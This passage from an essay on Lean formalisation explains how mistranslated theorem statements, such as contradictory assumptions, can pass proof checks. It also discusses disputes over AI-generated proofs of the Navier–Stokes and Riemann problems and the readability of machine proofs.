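Most training statements have had no such review, and a small slip can make one worthless. Suppose a problem says: seven pupils form two groups, one of which has one pupil more than the other. Show that the larger group has four. A correct translation is:

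```lean
theorem larger (a b : Nat) (h1 : a + b = 7)
    (h2 : a = b + 1) : a = 4 := by omega
```

Now suppose the translator writes 2 instead of 1 in the second assumption. The two groups would then have 2b + 2 pupils between them, which is an even number and can't be 7. No values of a and b satisfy both assumptions, so any conclusion follows:

```lean
theorem larger_wrong (a b : Nat) (h1 : a + b = 7)
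    (h2 : a = b + 2) : a = 100 := by omega
```

Lean accepts this proof and would also accept one for a = 4. A reader who saw only the expected conclusion and the passed check would have no reason to suspect a problem. The kernel, the list of axioms and Comparator would all give correct results, but for a theorem other than the intended one.

Lean can help to find this kind of mistake. The software can replace the conclusion with `False` and ask a prover to prove it. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. If it fails, they may still do so in a way that the prover missed. An example that satisfies them settles the matter:

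```lean
example : ∃ a b : Nat, a + b = 7 ∧ a = b + 1 :=
  ⟨4, 3, by omega⟩
```

Finding an example that satisfies a theorem's conditions is easy for a school exercise, but in research mathematics it can be as hard as the original problem. Suppose someone added to the Riemann hypothesis the condition that the imaginary part of s lies strictly between 0 and 10. The zeta function has no zeros in that range, because the first one above the real axis has an imaginary part of about 14.13. The theorem would then be true only because no zero meets its conditions, and a reader would have to know where the zeros are to notice.

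Other mistranslations leave the assumptions consistent but state a different problem. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. If the original problem is about differences between integers, translating it with natural numbers may produce a theorem that is easier, harder or false. Searching for contradictions won't find this error. A person or model has to compare the translation with the original, and a model can make mistakes in the comparison.

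### Which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI solved

People can agree about what a formal statement about the Navier–Stokes equations means and still disagree about whether it answers the Clay Institute's question. The equations describe the motion of fluids, and the question is whether smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down. Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* describes OpenAI's announcement of 8 September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the question in 88 hours.

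OpenAI put its results fully into Lean, according to Computational Complexity (2026). But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes what the agents had resolved as a forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The two kinds of breakdown are:

- *Unforced:* some smooth starting flow breaks down by itself.
- *Forced:* some smooth starting flow breaks down under some smooth force.

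An unforced breakdown also counts as a forced one, because the force can be zero. A forced breakdown doesn't imply an unforced one, so the forced statement is weaker.

OpenAI's side has a good argument based on the official wording of the prize problem, which lists four statements and requires a proof of only one. The two statements that describe a breakdown allow an outside force if it is smooth and dies away quickly enough. If OpenAI's formal statement includes the same conditions, a proof of it solves the problem as the institute set it.

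The opposing argument is that the official wording is broader than the question that makes the problem interesting. A force can be designed to drive a fluid towards breakdown, so the result doesn't show that a fluid would ever break down without one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced another solution. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls it stronger than OpenAI's.

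I find OpenAI's argument more convincing on the narrow question of the prize, but only if the conditions match, which human reviewers have to check. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* relays a BBC report that people had not yet verified the solution with the same confidence as the Riemann proof. Comparator can't settle the wider disagreement, because it needs a reference statement and the two sides would supply different ones. Much of the public quarrel in September was about credit, which a proof checker can't settle either.

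Agreeing on the reference statement before anyone has a proof would avoid some of this. The December discussion between Hernández and Rute included a call to work out how to specify target theorems in Lean. The Riemann hypothesis already had a reference statement in Mathlib, which is one reason the communities could certify the statement within a day.

### A correct proof that nobody understands yet

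The mathematician Daniel Litt called Alpöge's formal proof exceedingly likely to be correct, but added that no human understands it yet. Alpöge has acknowledged that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that he also said the Lean code contains a lot of obvious junk but compiles. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, expects that a joint effort could reduce the argument to a readable text of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

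In October, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a statement related to the Riemann hypothesis but weaker than it. Some weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that he could summarize the proof's argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

A pass/fail reward from Lean doesn't train a policy to do this work, since a proof full of unnecessary steps gets the same reward as a clear one. NanoProof's reward for shorter proofs discourages padding, but a short Lean proof may explain very little, because a single call to a powerful tactic can hide most of the reasoning.
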